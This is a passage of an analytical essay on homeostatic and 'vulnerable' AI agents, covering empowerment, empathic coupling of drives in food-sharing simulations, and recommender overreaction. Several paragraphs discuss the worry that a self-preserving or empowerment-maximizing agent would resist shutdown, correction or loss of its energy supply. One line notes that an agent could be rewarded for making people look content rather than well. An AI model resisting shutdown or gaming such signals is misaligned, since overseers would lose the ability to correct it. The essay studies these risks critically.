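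The abstract on the NeurIPS website replaces "superior" with "resilient" and softens other claims. It changes the claim that self-regulation in response to vulnerability "confers benefits under certain conditions" to the claim that adding vulnerability "can confer some benefits", and it drops the closing claim that "skin in the game" improves "fluid intelligence". But the abstract posted with the December revision of *Need is All You Need* keeps the older wording, including "superior abilities", so Man, Damasio and Neven do not seem to have meant the softer version as a correction. The revised file is 6,662 kilobytes and the original is 6,659, so the revision is unlikely to contain substantial new experiments.

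### Who cites the experiment

Later work on homeostasis in machines has drawn more on Man and Damasio's 2019 essay about feeling machines than on the classifier experiment. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, cite the essay as part of a growing interest in biologically inspired AI but do not cite the experiment. Man's later papers with Naoto Yoshida also cite the essay but not the experiment.

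A possible reason is that these researchers use a different method, homeostatic reinforcement learning. The designer gives an agent internal variables such as energy, each with a set point, and defines a "drive" that grows as the variables move away from their set points. The reward for any event is the resulting fall in drive:

reward = drive before − drive after

An agent gets more reward for a meal when it is hungry and, as Yoshida and colleagues point out, a negative reward for the same meal when it is already full. The classifier has no set point for its learning rate, so it gives this line of research little to build on.

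Some papers cite the experiment. *Multi-Scale Temporal Homeostasis Enables Efficient and Robust Neural Networks* (2026) lists it among its references. Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), whose ten authors include Damasio, cite it alongside the 2019 essay in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*. They use it to support the theoretical ideas that feeling tracks changes in an agent's prospects of survival and that stress can open an agent's habits to deeper revision. They also call research into the benefits of vulnerability a crucial step, and give the classifier as their example. But their section on empirical support omits the classifier and relies on reinforcement learning, including Yoshida and Man's simulations.

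Leaving it out is reasonable, because Christov-Moore and colleagues are interested in machines that generalize to situations unlike the ones they trained on. The classifier instead relearns from newly labelled examples after each swap.

### From vulnerability to care

Christov-Moore and colleagues start from the premise that an agent with a body is vulnerable. The world can damage or alter its senses, limbs and decision-making, and it drifts towards death if it does nothing. They argue that such an agent should maximize its empowerment, a measure from information theory of how far its actions can influence its future. A dead agent has zero empowerment, because every action leads to the same result. To keep many options open for a long time, an agent has to learn what causes what, and this knowledge transfers to new situations better than habits do. Other agents also affect its options. Cooperation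 often leaves everyone with more options, so an agent has a reason to keep its partners alive and able to act.

That reason lasts only as long as the partners are useful. A care robot that can repair itself has less reason to look after people than one that depends on them for repairs. Christov-Moore and colleagues reply that an agent may come to treat reliable partners as part of itself, so that looking after them becomes a form of looking after itself. They cite a simulation in which an agent gave up some of its freedom of action so that a "pet" could move about more. The agent had no explicit goal of helping; its goal was to maximize the variety of its future actions and states. But its designers had included the pet's states in the representation it worked from, so the simulation does not show an agent extending its concern to others unprompted.

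Empowerment also creates a safety problem. An agent built to keep its options open has a reason to stop people from switching it off, since that would leave it with none. Christov-Moore and colleagues concede that a self-preserving agent might resist shutdown or correction, but argue that a powerful agent with no stake in the world may be more dangerous. They add that a vulnerable agent may accept correction more readily because it shares people's priorities, though they offer no experiment comparing the two kinds of agent.

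### Empathy as the safeguard

Man, Damasio and Neven themselves warn about the danger of self-preserving machines at the end of *Need is All You Need*, and propose empathy as a safeguard. Their classifier hardly needs this safeguard, since it can only label pictures and adjust its own learning rate. Agents that compete for food are a better test of the proposal.

Man, by then at Feeling Machines LLC, built such agents with Yoshida, of Kyoto University. They published the first simulations in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024) and added an experiment on reading emotions in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025).

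The simplest simulation imitates an experiment in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent, the Possessor, has food and can eat it or pass it to the other, the Partner, which can do nothing. Each agent's energy is either high or low. At each step, high energy has a 10 per cent chance of turning low, and low energy stays low until the agent eats. If either agent's energy stays low for ten steps, the episode ends and the simulation resets.

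Yoshida and Man compared four kinds of Possessor. The first regulated only its own energy, and the second could also observe the Partner's. In the third, the Partner's drive counted towards the Possessor's own at half weight:

D = D(Possessor) + 0.5 × D(Partner)

The fourth Possessor could observe its Partner and was also coupled to it. Only the two coupled kinds learned to sustain both agents. The coupled Possessor that couldn't observe its Partner passed food very often, apparently as a precaution, while the one that could observe passed it more selectively, when the Partner was low.

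This result is easy to predict from the equations. Yoshida and Man set the drive to about 0.05 when energy is high and 3.00 when it is low, and a lower drive is better. If the Possessor's energy is high and the Partner's is low, the expected drives one step later are as follows.

| Possessor's action | Possessor's own drive | Partner's drive | Coupled drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eat | 0.05 | 3.00 | 1.55 |
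| Pass | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.37 |

A Possessor guided only by its own drive should eat, because passing leaves it with a 10 per cent risk of going hungry, but one guided by the coupled drive should pass. If the Possessor looks one step ahead, any coupling weight above 0.1 would make passing the better choice. Observation doesn't change either of the first two columns, so it can't make a selfish Possessor generous. Yoshida and Man note that eating is always optimal for a Possessor that regulates only itself.

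Helping also appeared only when the agents were coupled in two more demanding environments. In one, the Possessor had to carry food along a row of five positions to a trapped Partner. In the other, both agents moved freely over a flat field, but an agent that ran too low on energy or had a random accident couldn't move until the other fed it. One coupled agent fetched food for its stranded partner and got it moving again.

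In the 2025 experiment, the Possessor no longer had direct access to the Partner's state. Each agent displayed an "expression", a set of five numbers that a fixed network computed from its internal state. The Possessor learned to infer its own state from its expression, then applied the same decoding to the Partner's. In the row environment, pairs with a coupled Possessor lasted between about 2,100 and 2,800 steps on average, against about 350 when the Possessor only observed. The observing Possessors apparently let their Partners starve, since a Partner that started at the set point of 0 and never ate would last about 333 steps. An agent there loses 0.003 units of energy per step, and the episode ends if either agent's energy falls below −1.

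Even with a random, untrained decoder, coupled pairs lasted between about 1,100 and 1,600 steps, though with very wide variation. Yoshida and Man did not expect this, and suggest that it may have to do with energy being continuous in that environment. Reading the Partner's state accurately evidently helped, but it did not account for all of the benefit.

### A smaller test of the same idea

Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, rebuilt the comparison with a hand-written controller instead of a trained network, so that every step of a decision can be inspected. In a one-step version, the agent began with an energy of 0.55 and its partner with 0.20. The agent gave its food away only if the coupling weight exceeded about 0.91. Passing the food left the agent at 0.54 and the partner at 0.44, whereas eating it left the agent at 0.79 and the partner at 0.19.

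In a longer task, the agent had to fetch food from one end of a corridor and carry it to a partner at the other. Coupled agents did this, but uncoupled ones did not, even with access to the partner's state. The helping stopped when Sanyal cut the coupling or fed it an incorrect reading of the partner's energy. Helping also depended on how harsh the environment was. A coupling weight of 0.25 was enough when energy costs were low, but at medium or high costs no weight up to 1 led to a rescue in the time available.

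Sanyal argues that this is more than a social reward under another name, because the partner's distress changes the agent's internal state before the agent scores its options, and adds no separate term for the partner's welfare. The distinction is thin, because the score still includes the partner's distress directly. Sanyal implements one of the score's four quantities, the "body-budget error", as the agent's distress plus the weighted distress of its partner. Yoshida and Man's coupled drive has the same form, and rewards the Possessor half as much for relieving its Partner as for relieving itself.

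Both sets of simulations therefore support the claim that if a designer makes another agent's distress count as an agent's own, the agent will help when helping is feasible. Sanyal accepts much of this, writing that the negative result holds for this controller and does not rule out observation leading to helping in a richer one.

The simulations leave much of the worry about self-preservation unanswered. They show that the worry is justified, since uncoupled agents let their partners starve. But no one in them tries to switch an agent off, and an agent that gives its partner's distress half the weight of its own would still put itself first when both were equally hungry. Decoding a partner's expressions also relies on both agents producing them in exactly the same way. A machine could not learn to read a person by studying its own expressions unless its internal states and expressions resembled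 human ones. A machine that judged people's well-being from their faces would also be rewarded for making them look content, which is sometimes easier than making them well.

### Recommenders that follow too closely

In *Need is All You Need*, Man, Damasio and Neven also worry about recommender systems that follow people's tastes too closely. A change of taste is a concept shift, so a learner that copes well with concept shift would also be good at following tastes, including passing ones.

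In the single-weight case described earlier, the last 69 examples account for half of the weight's value at a learning rate of 0.01, while at 0.1 the last seven do. A recommender with the higher rate could let one bad evening's viewing outweigh months of ordinary habits. If, like the homeostatic learner, it hardly lowered its rate in calm periods, it would keep overreacting after a person's tastes had settled. Recommendations also influence what people watch, so the system could reinforce the passing taste it had just detected.

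### Whether a simulated need is a need

Damasio remarked in 2026 that a computer with electricity is in no danger of dying, which implies that neither the classifier nor a simulated agent with an energy of −0.9 has anything at stake. Sanyal is similarly modest about the corridor agents and disclaims any finding about empathy, consciousness or moral status.

Christov-Moore and colleagues propose a test that applies to machines made of any material. They call an agent sensitive if the environment can change its senses, actions or decision-making, and mortal if it can enter a state it cannot recover from, with nobody to reset it. The homeostatic learner is sensitive, and their list of ways to build sensitivity into a simulation includes adjusting a learning rate according to the agent's state. The learner is harder to call mortal, because the published algorithm has no losing state.

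Yoshida and Man's agents come closer, since they use up energy and can starve. But the simulation resets when they starve, which Christov-Moore and colleagues' definition of mortality rules out. Yoshida and Man define vulnerability as a loop in which an agent's poor condition makes it worse at looking after itself. Of their three environments, only the open field has such a loop, because hunger can stop an agent from moving there. In the other two, a hungry agent can do everything a well-fed one can until the episode ends. Coupled agents helped their partners in all three, so helping did not require vulnerability in this sense.

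An agent trained to keep its energy up has a reason to resist anyone who cuts off its supply, so the safety worry applies whether or not the agent really feels a need.
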